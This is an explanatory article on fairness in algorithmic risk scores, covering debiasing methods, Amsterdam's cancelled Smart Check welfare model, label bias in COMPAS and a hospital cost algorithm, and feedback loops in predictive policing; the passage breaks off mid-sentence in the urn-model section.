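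According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), in-processing typically gives the best balance between accuracy and fairness because it optimises both at once. Pre-processing works with any type of model but often gives no strong guarantee of how much accuracy will be lost. The fairness researcher Hilde Weerts sees a problem with optimising under a constraint at all. A developer may require an algorithm to select equal numbers of men and women, but, as Weerts says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, "there are a billion ways to achieve that", and many of them may have nothing to do with the reason for wanting equal numbers.

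Post-processing leaves the model as it is and changes what happens to its output. The simplest version sets a separate threshold for each group. Kamiran and Calders worked out what such changes cost when a developer has only yes-or-no predictions and must pick at random which ones to reverse:

loss of accuracy = (2 × accuracy − 1) × smaller group's share of the population × reduction in the gap

If a model is 80 per cent accurate, closing a gap of 10 percentage points between two groups of equal size lowers its accuracy by 3 points. If the model also gives scores, the developer can reverse the least certain predictions first. The first reductions in the gap then lower accuracy by less, and further reductions lower it by more as the developer reaches more certain predictions.

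Equalised odds may require some randomness. The standard method, which Agrawal and colleagues describe, calculates the probability with which to remove or add a flag in each group. Two people from the same group with the same prediction can therefore get different results by chance.

Adjusting scores doesn't require retraining the model, so an agency can do it with a product it bought and cannot alter. But most of these methods require each person's group membership at the time of the decision. When the group is race, this raises the constitutional problem that reweighting largely avoids.

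### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam reweighted the training data for a welfare model, Smart Check, and then tested the model on real applications. Smart Check was meant to pick out social assistance applications worth investigating, a first screening that a caseworker normally does. Investigators can then demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors among those it did, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

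*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports, describes the algorithm's technical history. Lighthouse obtained the models and wrote tests that the city ran on its own confidential data. The model was an explainable boosting machine, a type designed to be readable. It used 15 features, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

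The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, according to *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), by Lighthouse with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. More than half of these records were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of the people they screened. The city also admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

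The city measured fairness by the "false positive share", the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group. The false positive rate instead divides by only those who did not warrant investigation. The city reasoned that a needless investigation does harm and that all groups should bear this burden equally. It rejected comparing the share of flags that were wrong in each group because it considered that measure too narrowly focused on efficiency.

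Lighthouse calculated four measures for the first model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

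The first three measures show a bias against non-Dutch applicants. The last shows a bias against Dutch applicants, since a flag on one of them was more likely to be a mistake. The figures imply that 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in these data warranted investigation, compared with 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants, so the measures could not all have been equal for both groups.

The city also ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14 per cent more likely than women.

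Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers for bias. They made the opposite mistakes, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

The city then reweighted the training data by nationality. Among investigation-worthy applicants, it raised the weight of Western nationals and lowered that of non-Western nationals. Among the other applicants, it did the reverse. The formula adjusts weights in these directions when the non-Western group has more positive labels. Afterwards, the two groups' false positive shares were almost equal, and the city's tests suggested that the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. In its Dutch Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive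 characteristics.

Reweighting widened other gaps. Flags on Dutch applicants had already been wrong more often than flags on non-Dutch applicants, and reducing the wrong flags on non-Dutch applicants increased that difference. Full-time parents had already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap grew too. The city did not notice the gap for parents because its bias analysis did not include whether applicants had children.

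Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting might help migrants as a whole, but the model could still discriminate against migrant women, for example. This can happen because the formula gives everyone in a group with the same label the same weight. Suppose that group A in the earlier example consists of 50 women, 20 with a positive label, and 50 men, 40 with a positive label. Reweighting lowers the women's positive rate from 40 to 27 per cent and the men's from 80 to 69 per cent. The group's overall rate now matches group B's, but the gap between its men and women is as wide as before.

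### The live pilot and its cancellation

Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The pilot began in April according to the city and in June according to Lighthouse. Enforcement staff checked each flagged application before any full investigation began.

This time the bias was in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also increased the number of investigations, and its flags were correct about as often as the caseworkers' had been.

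A later summary on the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It says that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The claim about false positives is hard to reconcile with Lighthouse's findings, because more flags with the same success rate must mean more wrong flags. Lighthouse's version is more convincing because it worked from the city's aggregate counts. Lighthouse also acknowledges that the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

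In late November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot, and the city council endorsed his decision in April 2024. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. The project manager had wanted another 12 months of testing, but conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. In March 2022 an advisory council of benefit recipients and their advocates had already called for an end to the experiment.

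Screening went back to the caseworkers, whom the city's analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the reporters that going back to them was also a decision in favour of a biased process. The city promised a report on human bias in welfare decisions but had postponed it several times by June 2025. The pilot gives good grounds for rejecting this model, but it does not show that the caseworkers are fairer, because the model replaced their screening during the pilot and the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

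### Why the correction did not hold

The training data differed greatly from the applications the model later had to screen. The correction worked in the city's tests but failed in the pilot, and why it failed is less clear.

Lighthouse suggests that the threshold was too low. A model trained on records in which more than half the people warranted investigation will tend to overestimate risk among ordinary applicants. This would explain the extra investigations, and the city could easily have fixed that problem by raising the threshold. Lighthouse does not think the low threshold explains why the bias changed direction.

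The lower base rate does not explain this either. A group's false positive share is its false positive rate multiplied by the share of its members who do not warrant investigation. If 60 per cent of non-Dutch and 47 per cent of Dutch applicants warrant investigation, equal false positive shares require a false positive rate about 1.3 times as high for the non-Dutch. If those rates had carried over to a pilot in which few people in either group warranted investigation, the model would have wrongly flagged a larger share of non-Dutch than Dutch applicants. It wrongly flagged a smaller share, so the error rates must have changed.

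Chance may have played a part. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in six even if the model treated men and women alike. If it wrongly flagged twice as many of each, the resulting gap or a larger one would appear only about one time in thirty, which would make chance a much weaker explanation.

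Caseworker bias is another possible explanation, but a partial one at best. The pilot model learned from investigations by city employees, and it erred against women and Dutch nationals, as the caseworkers did. But the first model learned from the same investigations and erred in the opposite direction.

### Six adjustments to a college's risk scores

Many public bodies buy their risk tools and cannot retrain them as Amsterdam did. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines what such a buyer can achieve by adjusting the output. The study used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario, Canada. The college buys software to predict which new students will not complete their programmes, and advisers contact the students it flags and offer help.

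The researchers could not experiment on the commercial product, so they built a model of the same general type and treated it as a black box. They applied six published debiasing methods separately for age, gender and residency, and measured the results on 42,138 held-out records.

In this study, a "positive" is a student the model predicts will succeed, so a false positive is a struggling student the model fails to flag. Before any adjustment, the model missed 56 per cent of struggling international students and 44 per cent of struggling domestic ones. It flagged about 8 per cent of all international students and 24 per cent of domestic ones.

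| Method | How it works | Predictions changed (age / gender / residency) | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GetFair | Tunes one threshold for everyone | 1,189 / 942 / 942 | Small changes |
| Decoupled classifiers | Recalibrate scores separately for each group | 23 / 0 / 0 | Almost no change |
| Reject option | Reverses uncertain predictions according to group | 1,693 / 1,688 / 1,141 | Gap in flagging by residency grew from 16 to 21 points |
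| Modification with bias scores | Reverses predictions that pass a learned bias threshold | 0 / 4,842 / 76 | Share of struggling women missed rose from 56 to 84 per cent, and of men from 41 to 73 per cent |
| Bias mitigation | Replaces predictions that seem to depend on group | 86 / 0 / 706 | Share of struggling international students missed rose from 56 to 77 per cent |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction | Sets a threshold for each group to flag half its members | 14,326 / 14,329 / 15,485 | Near-equal flagging, but of about half of all students |

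McConvey and colleagues use "fairness theatre" for cases in which the fairness figures on a dashboard improve while the errors that affect students and advisers stay the same or get worse. Their clearest example is the use of a method called modification with bias scores to correct for gender. After the correction, the model correctly predicted success for more than 99 per cent of successful students in every gender category, making the rates nearly equal. But it did so by predicting success for almost everyone, which removed thousands of students from the advisers' lists, including many who needed help.

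Two methods corrected in the wrong direction. Both require one group to be designated as disadvantaged, and the researchers' versions used the smallest group. For residency, the smallest group was international students, for whom the model already predicted success more often than for domestic students. The methods further raised the number of international students predicted to succeed, so even fewer of those who were struggling got an adviser's attention.

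When the researchers instead chose the group with the lowest rate of predicted success, the reject option narrowed the gap in flagging from 16 points to 9 but raised the share of struggling domestic students the system missed from 44 to 50 per cent. Bias mitigation then changed no predictions.

Two of these failures count less against the methods because they resulted from the researchers' choices. The researchers' implementation picked the smallest group, but a college that knew its students could choose better. The researchers also set the target of flagging half of all students. With a target of 15 per cent, the same technique could have given near-equal flagging without overwhelming the advisers. The study covers one college and uses a stand-in model, and the researchers do not expect its exact error rates to apply elsewhere.

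The test data included 42 students of unknown gender, a category that combined non-binary students with people who had not answered. The model correctly predicted success for 67 per cent of those in this group who went on to succeed, compared with over 90 per cent of the women and men who did. None of the six methods really improved the results for this group. Decoupled classifiers, for example, had too few cases to learn a separate correction.

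### How debiasing performs on new data

In 2020, Agrawal and colleagues examined how well debiasing carries over to people outside the training data. They tested reweighting, the equalised-odds adjustment and a more general adjustment of their own on nine data sets, including COMPAS. They repeated the whole procedure on 100 different splits of each data set into training and test records.

The results varied widely between splits. In nearly all the experiments, debiasing improved fairness on the test records in some splits and worsened it in others. In four of the nine experiments, no method reached full fairness. On COMPAS, the equalised-odds adjustment had essentially no effect on the gap in false positive rates, although closing that gap is part of its purpose.

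Some of these failures occurred because the researchers, in several experiments, judged reweighting by measures other than statistical parity, which it was designed to achieve. That does not explain the failures of the third method, which can target whichever measure the researchers choose. The researchers also left every model at its default settings, and careful tuning might have produced steadier results.

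Fairness measures are harder to estimate than accuracy because they depend on each group separately. If the true false positive rate is 30 per cent, an estimate from 5,000 people will typically be off by about 0.6 percentage points, and one from 50 people by about 6.5. A correction fitted to the smaller sample may be adjusting for a sampling error of that size. Agrawal and colleagues proved that the uncertainty grows as a group's share of the data shrinks, and confirmed it with simulated data. They also found that a partial correction gave fairer results on new data than a full one in 12 of 27 combinations of method and experiment.

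Later work has not settled which methods are most reliable. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) introduced software called FairPrep because pre-processing methods still had no standard evaluation tools. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) cites a comparison on image tasks in which debiasing methods made performance more equal across groups by lowering it for all of them. It notes a lack of similar studies on tabular data, the kind that risk scores use.

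Reweighting balances the training data exactly, and group thresholds balance the data used to set them. The chosen measure will stay close to balanced for new applicants or defendants only if they resemble the people in those data and each group is large enough for reliable estimates. Neither method guarantees balance on other measures, or for groups that nobody thought to check, such as parents in Amsterdam.

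## When the recorded outcome is a poor measure of the real one

The methods described so far measure errors against the recorded outcome. A court wants to know who will commit another crime, but its records show only whom the police arrested. A method can therefore equalise errors between groups in predicting arrest but leave them unequal in predicting crime. This happens because of label bias, an error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups. For example, the same offence may lead to arrest more often in one group than in another.

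Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups, A and B, get a score of 30 per cent, and police later arrest 300 people in each group. The score is calibrated for arrest. But suppose police catch 75 per cent of the people who reoffend in group A and only 50 per cent in group B. Then 400 people in group A reoffended, and 600 in group B. A judge who knows that police catch 60 per cent of reoffenders overall might read the score as a 50 per cent chance of reoffending. That overstates the risk for group A by 10 points and understates it for group B by 10. Comparing scores with arrests cannot reveal the mistake, because they match in each group.

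Johndrow and Lum responded to biased labels by assuming that average risk is the same for every race. A more cautious response is to work out how much label bias would overturn a finding.

### Hidden reoffenders

In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) developed this kind of sensitivity analysis for risk scores. The parameter α is the share of a group who are hidden reoffenders, people who commit a new offence but are never arrested for it.

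For simplicity, the main analysis assumes that police never arrest an innocent person and that they arrest every Black defendant who reoffends. The researchers call both assumptions implausible, but the second can be relaxed by reading α as the *extra* share of hidden reoffenders among white defendants.

The records count each hidden reoffender as someone who did not reoffend. If the tool flagged that person, what looks like a false positive was a correct flag. If the tool gave a low score, what looks like a correct low score was a missed case. Nobody knows how many hidden reoffenders the tool flagged, but the two extremes, all of them or none, set limits on the true error rates. With TP, FP, FN and TN as the recorded shares of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives, the limits are:

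(FP − α) / (FP + TN − α) ≤ true false positive rate ≤ FP / (FP + TN − α)

FN / (FN + TP + α) ≤ true false negative rate ≤ (FN + α) / (FN + TP + α)

TP / (TP + FP) ≤ true predictive value ≤ (TP + α) / (TP + FP)

For COMPAS, Fogliato and colleagues set α at 0.12. This raises the reoffending rate of white defendants from the recorded 39 per cent to 51 per cent, the recorded rate for Black defendants. In ProPublica's counts, it means that 294 of the 2,454 white defendants were hidden reoffenders. Putting those counts into the formulas gives these limits:

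| | Black, as recorded | White, as recorded | White, if COMPAS flagged all 294 | White, if COMPAS flagged none of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 5% | 29% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 37% | 60% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% | 94% | 59% |

Even if both groups reoffended equally often, the false positive rate would still be at least 16 points higher for Black defendants, and the false negative rate at least 8 points higher for white defendants. At least one of these gaps would be wider than in the records, because the false positive gap narrows only if COMPAS flagged fewer than 23 per cent of the unrecorded reoffenders, and the false negative gap narrows only if it flagged more than 52 per cent.

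This weakens the common defence that COMPAS's unequal error rates merely reflect different base rates. Equal base rates would make equal error rates possible but would not produce them. However, the 0.12 figure is an assumption chosen to equalise the groups' base rates, not an estimate of how many people escaped arrest. It also depends on recorded base rates that ProPublica's sampling error inflated.

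The finding that COMPAS is calibrated by race is fragile too. If hidden reoffenders made up 7 per cent of white defendants, COMPAS would fail a standard calibration test however they were distributed across the scores. It would fail another test with 20 hidden reoffenders if all of them had a score of 8, where the recorded gap between the races was already widest.

Label bias can also make a fair score look unfair. A score built from records of people sentenced in Pennsylvania between 2004 and 2006 overstated white offenders' risk of rearrest. But it would pass the calibration test for reoffending if 1,001 of the 31,607 white offenders had reoffended without being rearrested, which would be only 6.9 per cent of the white offenders who reoffended. In that case, an agency that lowered white offenders' scores to match their rearrest rate could end up understating their risk of reoffending.

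Assuming so little can make the limits too wide to be useful. At an α of 0.12, the true AUC of COMPAS for white defendants could be anywhere from 0.51, close to guessing, to 0.84.

In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate the missing offences instead. They used the records of 10,000 people from Harris County, Texas, to calculate each person's score on four tools in current use. Black people scored 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than white people of the same sex with a similar age and arrest record.

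The researchers then used national surveys of drug use and of crime victims to estimate how often each type of offence leads to arrest in each demographic group. If 10 per cent of a group's offences lead to arrest and police made 20 arrests, the group committed about 200 offences, 180 of them missing from the records. The researchers assigned the missing offences at random within each group, but gave more to people with earlier arrests for the same offence. Among people with similar *offence* records, the gap between Black and white scores grew to between 4.5 and 11 points.

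The direction of that change follows almost automatically from the survey estimates. If white people commit more offences per arrest, a white person with the same number of offences as a Black person will have a shorter arrest record, and the tools score arrest records. The size of the change is more informative, but it depends on the researchers' decisions to apply national arrest rates to one county and allocate offences at random. The gap between Black and white scores remained when they varied their assumptions, while the results for Hispanic people were unstable.

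### Arrests for violent crime

Evaluators often try to avoid label bias by counting only arrests for violence, because police have less discretion to ignore violent crimes. The racial make-up of the people they arrest for such crimes also roughly matches what victims report in surveys. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined this assumption using about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. The share of incidents that led to an arrest was:

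| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Among robberies and assaults known to the police, arrests understate violence by Black offenders more than violence by white offenders, which is the opposite of the pattern for drug offences.

Much of the difference comes from where the incidents happened. Police in Memphis made an arrest in 26 per cent of simple assaults, compared with 54 per cent in and around Nashville. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51 per cent of the Tennessee incidents with a Black offender and only 5 per cent of those with a white offender, so the state as a whole has a large racial gap in arrest rates.

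Fogliato and colleagues suggest two reasons why arrests are less common where more of the offenders are Black. Police may put less effort into solving violence against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data cannot separate these explanations, and differences in how police forces record crime may also contribute. After they adjusted for the details of each incident, the remaining racial difference for assaults was close to zero on average, though its direction varied with the victim's race and the kind of area.

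These differences matter for a risk score even if police treat everyone within a city alike. Suppose two people, one in Memphis and one in Nashville, each have a 20 per cent chance of committing an assault. At these arrest rates, the Memphis resident has about a 5 per cent chance of committing an assault and being arrested for it, and the Nashville resident about 11 per cent. A statewide model whose predictors pick up the difference between the cities will rate the Nashville resident as about twice as dangerous.

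The incident data have gaps. Victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019, and the records count most Hispanic people as white. But the data still show that label bias in arrest records does not always run in the same direction. A correction that assumes police always over-arrest Black offenders could be right for drug possession and wrong for robbery.

### When an extra predictor makes a score worse

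*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that adding predictors may not improve a prediction when the label is biased. Developers often include every predictor they have because they assume that more information can only help. The paper's main example of such a predictor is the neighbourhood where a person lives.

Suppose two people have three past arrests each. One lives in a heavily policed area, where half of all offences lead to arrest, and has therefore committed about 6 offences. The other lives where a quarter do, and has committed about 12. Suppose also that people's behaviour drifts towards the average, which is 8 offences, and that each person moves halfway there in the next period. The forecasts are then:

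| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 3 | 3 |
| Past offences | 6 | 12 |
| Expected future offences | 7 | 10 |
| Expected future arrests | 3.5 | 2.5 |

A model that uses only past arrests predicts three future arrests for each of two people. Adding the neighbourhood improves the prediction of arrests, but the model then gives the higher score to the person who will commit fewer offences.

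The general result compares a model that uses some predictors X with one that also uses an extra predictor Z. Both models learn to predict the proxy, such as arrest. When an evaluator judges them by the *true* outcome, the change in mean squared error from adding Z works out as:

change in error = average variance of the larger model's predictions among people with the same X − 2 × average covariance of those predictions with the true outcome among the same people

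The first term cannot be negative. If people who offend less get higher predictions than others with the same X, the covariance is negative and the second term also increases the error. In a model that is linear in Z, this happens when, among people with the same X, Z is positively related to arrest and negatively related to offending, or the other way round. The formula also implies that a predictor can increase the error even when it is related to arrest and offending in the same direction, if the covariance is less than half the variance. When the label's errors are random and unrelated to the predictors, the usual advice that extra information helps is correct.

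Developers can check how a predictor relates to arrest, but they have to assume how it relates to offending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried a range of assumptions on 25,918 felony cases from a large US county. They fitted one model with age and past arrests, and another that also included whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district, then simulated future offending. The smaller model predicted it better when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to offend than others with the same age and record. The larger model did better when they assumed that these people were sufficiently more likely to offend, but the simulations cannot establish which assumption is true.

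Dropping race-related predictors on the COMPAS data reduced accuracy in predicting rearrest, but accuracy in predicting offending may have fallen by less, or even risen.

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. None of these is relevant to strokes, but they identify people who use a lot of health care, so the model may work less well for people who use little.

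### The hospital algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known successful repair of label bias comes from health care. US health systems use risk scores to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial tool for this purpose. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

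Outside researchers usually have to guess why a commercial algorithm produces a disparity. Obermeyer and colleagues had detailed data on a tool in use, including patients' scores, medical costs and health, so they could compare the health of Black and white patients who had the same score. The Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

The tool's label was the cost of a patient's future care. Black patients have less access to care, so health systems spend less on them than on equally sick white patients. A model that predicts cost correctly will therefore give Black patients lower scores than white patients who are just as sick. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025), the tool predicted costs equally well for both groups. Checking its predictions only against recorded costs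 would therefore not have revealed the problem.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that completely removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The new label did not fully remove the disparity.

The researchers took the findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias on national data covering more than 3.5 million patients. Together they then built a version that combined predicted cost with a prediction of how many active chronic conditions a patient would have, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. On one measure, this reduced the bias by more than four-fifths. Because the developers had changed what the model predicted, they did not need to adjust scores or set separate thresholds by race.

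Zanger-Tishler and colleagues later extended the finding, using a synthetic version of the hospital data that the original researchers had released to protect patients' privacy. They kept cost as the label but removed past costs and demographic details, leaving 128 of 150 predictors. They counted how many of the selected patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. At every programme size they tested, the smaller model found more of these high-need patients and selected more Black patients than the full model did. A hospital that cannot change a tool's label may therefore be able to improve the tool by removing predictors like these.

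Other researchers have used the case to develop routine checks. One item on the 2022 checklist is whether a model's target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. The 2025 study tested AEquity, a method that compares possible labels to find the least biased one. AEquity needed only 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the available data, to choose between total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) points out that the original findings came from one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The manufacturer's national check partly addresses that concern, but it covers the same algorithm, and other tools may use different labels.

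### Why the same repair is rarely possible for crime

The hospital repair worked because patients' files already recorded their chronic conditions, which reflect medical need more closely than cost does. Chronic conditions are still an imperfect label, since a condition enters the file only after a doctor diagnoses it. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, cite estimates that 29 per cent of uninsured Americans with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 16 per cent of those with insurance. But researchers can measure that error by testing people's blood, as a US national health survey does.

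No equivalent test exists for crime. Undiscovered offences leave no record, and convictions come from the same process as arrests. Some people report their own offences in surveys, but the detailed surveys mostly cover young people in a few places. Victim surveys record how people perceived an offender, so researchers cannot link the answers to a particular defendant's later behaviour. Predictions may also have influenced where police looked for crime.

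The difficulty affects predictions of offending but not every prediction that courts make. For example, a court knows directly whether a defendant came to a hearing, although its records may not show why someone stayed away.

### Partial answers for criminal justice

Restricting the label to violent arrests helps somewhat. In the Harris County simulation, the gap between Black and white people with similar estimated offence records was 7.1 points on the Public Safety Assessment's score for any new arrest and 4.7 points on its score for violent arrests. But the violent-arrest label has the geographical errors found in the 16-state data, and violent arrests are rarer, so a larger share of the tool's flags will be wrong. A score that combines different violent crimes will also understate the risk from people more likely to commit rape, because police make arrests in about a quarter of recorded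 rapes and well over half of aggravated assaults.

Zilka and colleagues recommend giving less weight to arrests for offences such as drug possession, where the chance of arrest probably differs most between groups. They also recommend evaluating tools against local patterns of enforcement. Both recommendations are sensible, but deciding how much to discount an arrest still requires an estimate of how often people offend without being arrested.

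Another option is to build the label's error into the model. For diabetes, Mikhaeil and colleagues assumed that uninsured people need more severe symptoms before they get a diagnosis, and set the size of that difference using published estimates of undiagnosed cases. If 10 per cent of people in both groups have diabetes, for example, about 8.4 per cent of insured people and 7.1 per cent of uninsured people will have a recorded diagnosis. Ordinary models trained on diagnoses understated the risk, and those that included insurance status understated it more for uninsured people. The corrected model closely matched the true rates in both groups.

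They also applied this approach to simulated crime data based on the neighbourhood example. Their model predicted offending better than ordinary models that either included or omitted the neighbourhood, and nearly as well as a model trained on offending itself. But the researchers had given it assumptions close to the values that generated the data. When they supplied a wrong value for the relationship between policing and offending, its errors again varied with the neighbourhood. Nobody can check that value for real crime, but the method can still show how much a score depends on it. If the correction differs by race, the model also needs each defendant's race, which carries the same legal risk as other race-conscious scoring.

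Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a way to test, without the true outcome, whether a score predicts its intended outcome better than something it should not be predicting, such as race. The evaluator recalibrates the score separately for each outcome and compares the errors person by person. COMPAS did not pass when rearrest was compared with race, though it only narrowly missed the significance threshold. It also did not pass when rearrest was compared with being under 25. Its AUC was 0.70 for rearrest and 0.69 for being under 25. Coston treats such failures as inconclusive.

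The result for age calls for particular caution because prediction errors tend to be smaller for rarer outcomes. Forecasting the average risk for everyone gives a mean squared error of 0.16 for an outcome that 20 per cent of people have and 0.25 for one that half have. Even among the quarter of defendants with the highest COMPAS scores, only 31 per cent were under 25, while rearrest was much more common. The test may therefore favour age for reasons unrelated to what COMPAS measures. Passing the test would not have validated the label either, as Coston acknowledges. A score can predict rearrest better than it predicts race or age even if rearrest is a poor measure of crime.

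## When predictions shape the data that follow

Label bias can exist before anyone builds a model, but a feedback loop starts when an agency acts on the model's predictions. The predictions determine where police look, police record the crimes they find there, and those records are used to make the next predictions. An early error can then persist or grow, even if officers treat every offence they see alike.

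Suppose two areas have the same amount of crime. Police make 600 patrols in area A and 400 in area B, and one patrol in ten finds an offence. The records show 60 offences in A and 40 in B. If police then assign the next 1,000 patrols in proportion to recorded crime, they will send 600 to A and 400 to B, and will again record 60 offences in A and 40 in B.

Most research on these loops concerns place-based predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen and police patrol the areas with the highest forecasts. PredPol, for years a leading US product, divides a city into squares 500 feet on each side. It adapts a method that seismologists use for aftershocks:

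forecast rate in a square = μ + sum over past crimes of θω e^(−ω × time since the crime)

μ is the square's baseline rate, θ is the number of further crimes that each crime is expected to set off, and ω controls how quickly that effect fades. The formula uses only recorded crimes, so a square where police record more will get a higher forecast.

### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve* (2016) applied PredPol's published algorithm to drug crime in Oakland, California. Nobody has a complete record of drug offences, so Lum and Isaac estimated where drug users lived. They built a synthetic population, a set of invented residents who together match the census. Each resident had a gender, age, race, household income and home location, according to an American Mathematical Society explainer. Lum and Isaac then used a 2011 national health survey to get the probability that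 a person with a given profile had used illegal drugs.

Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, whose residents are largely non-white and poor, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them. Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on police records for each day of 2011 and found that it would have exposed Black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal.

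That result came from a skew already in the records, which the algorithm reproduced without any feedback. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20 per cent more crime in every targeted square, and added the extra crimes to the data for later forecasts. The gap between forecasts for targeted squares and for the rest grew wider than it did without them.

The simulation assumes that patrols in Oakland would find 20 per cent more crime, so it cannot show whether they would really have found that much more, or any more at all. The simulated feedback loop is also limited, because the extra crimes add at most a fifth to a square's records.

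Critics objected that PredPol does not forecast drug crime and that people do not always use drugs at home. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, Lum replied that drug crime was a useful test because health surveys offer a comparison that does not depend on the police, and that any records distorted by uneven policing or reporting raise the same problem. About 65 per cent of the recorded incidents concerned possession, and research suggests that most drug use happens indoors. Home addresses are a weaker guide to where people sell drugs, but the feedback result requires only that patrols find additional crime.

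### The urn model

In Lum and Isaac's simulation, police still recorded crimes in squares that they did not target. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, began with a more extreme case, in which an area without a patrol produces no records. One officer covers two areas, and an urn holds a red ball for each crime recorded in area A and a black ball for each crime recorded in area B. Each day has three steps:

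1. Draw a ball at random and send the officer to the matching area.
2. Put the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

If crime is equally common in both areas, the share of red balls eventually settles, but not necessarily at half. Its final value is a random draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. Starting with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. Starting with 60 red and 40 black, the red share will probably end up between 50 and 70 per cent, and further patrolling will not correct the imbalance.

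If the crime rates differ, the area with more crime eventually gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues give the example of an officer who finds crime on 10 per cent of visits to one area and 11 per cent of visits to the other. The second area should get 52 per cent of visits if they are allocated in proportion to crime, but in the long run it gets all of them.

This drift can be very slow, however. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour, the second area's share takes about 67,000 patrols to reach even 60 per cent at the model's average rate of drift. The drift is faster when crime rates differ more or when the software discards old records, as PredPol does. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn with Lum and Isaac's estimates for the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents, giving each ball a 1 per cent chance of being removed each day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model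 moved towards sending the officer only to the busier area, which should have had 57 per cent of visits.

Residents' reports weaken the feedback loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. If residents report crime at its true rate, and reported and discovered crimes count equally, the second area in the example with rates of 10 and 11 per cent ends up with 54 per cent of visits, close to the correct 52. In Ensign and colleagues' simulations, however, PredPol's algorithm still seemed prone to runaway feedback when the data included many reported crimes.

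### Correcting for where police went

Ensign and colleagues' correction changes the third step. When the officer finds a crime, the model draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the two draws differ in colour. If *p* is the share of red balls and λ is the chance of finding a crime on a visit, the probabilities of adding a ball are:

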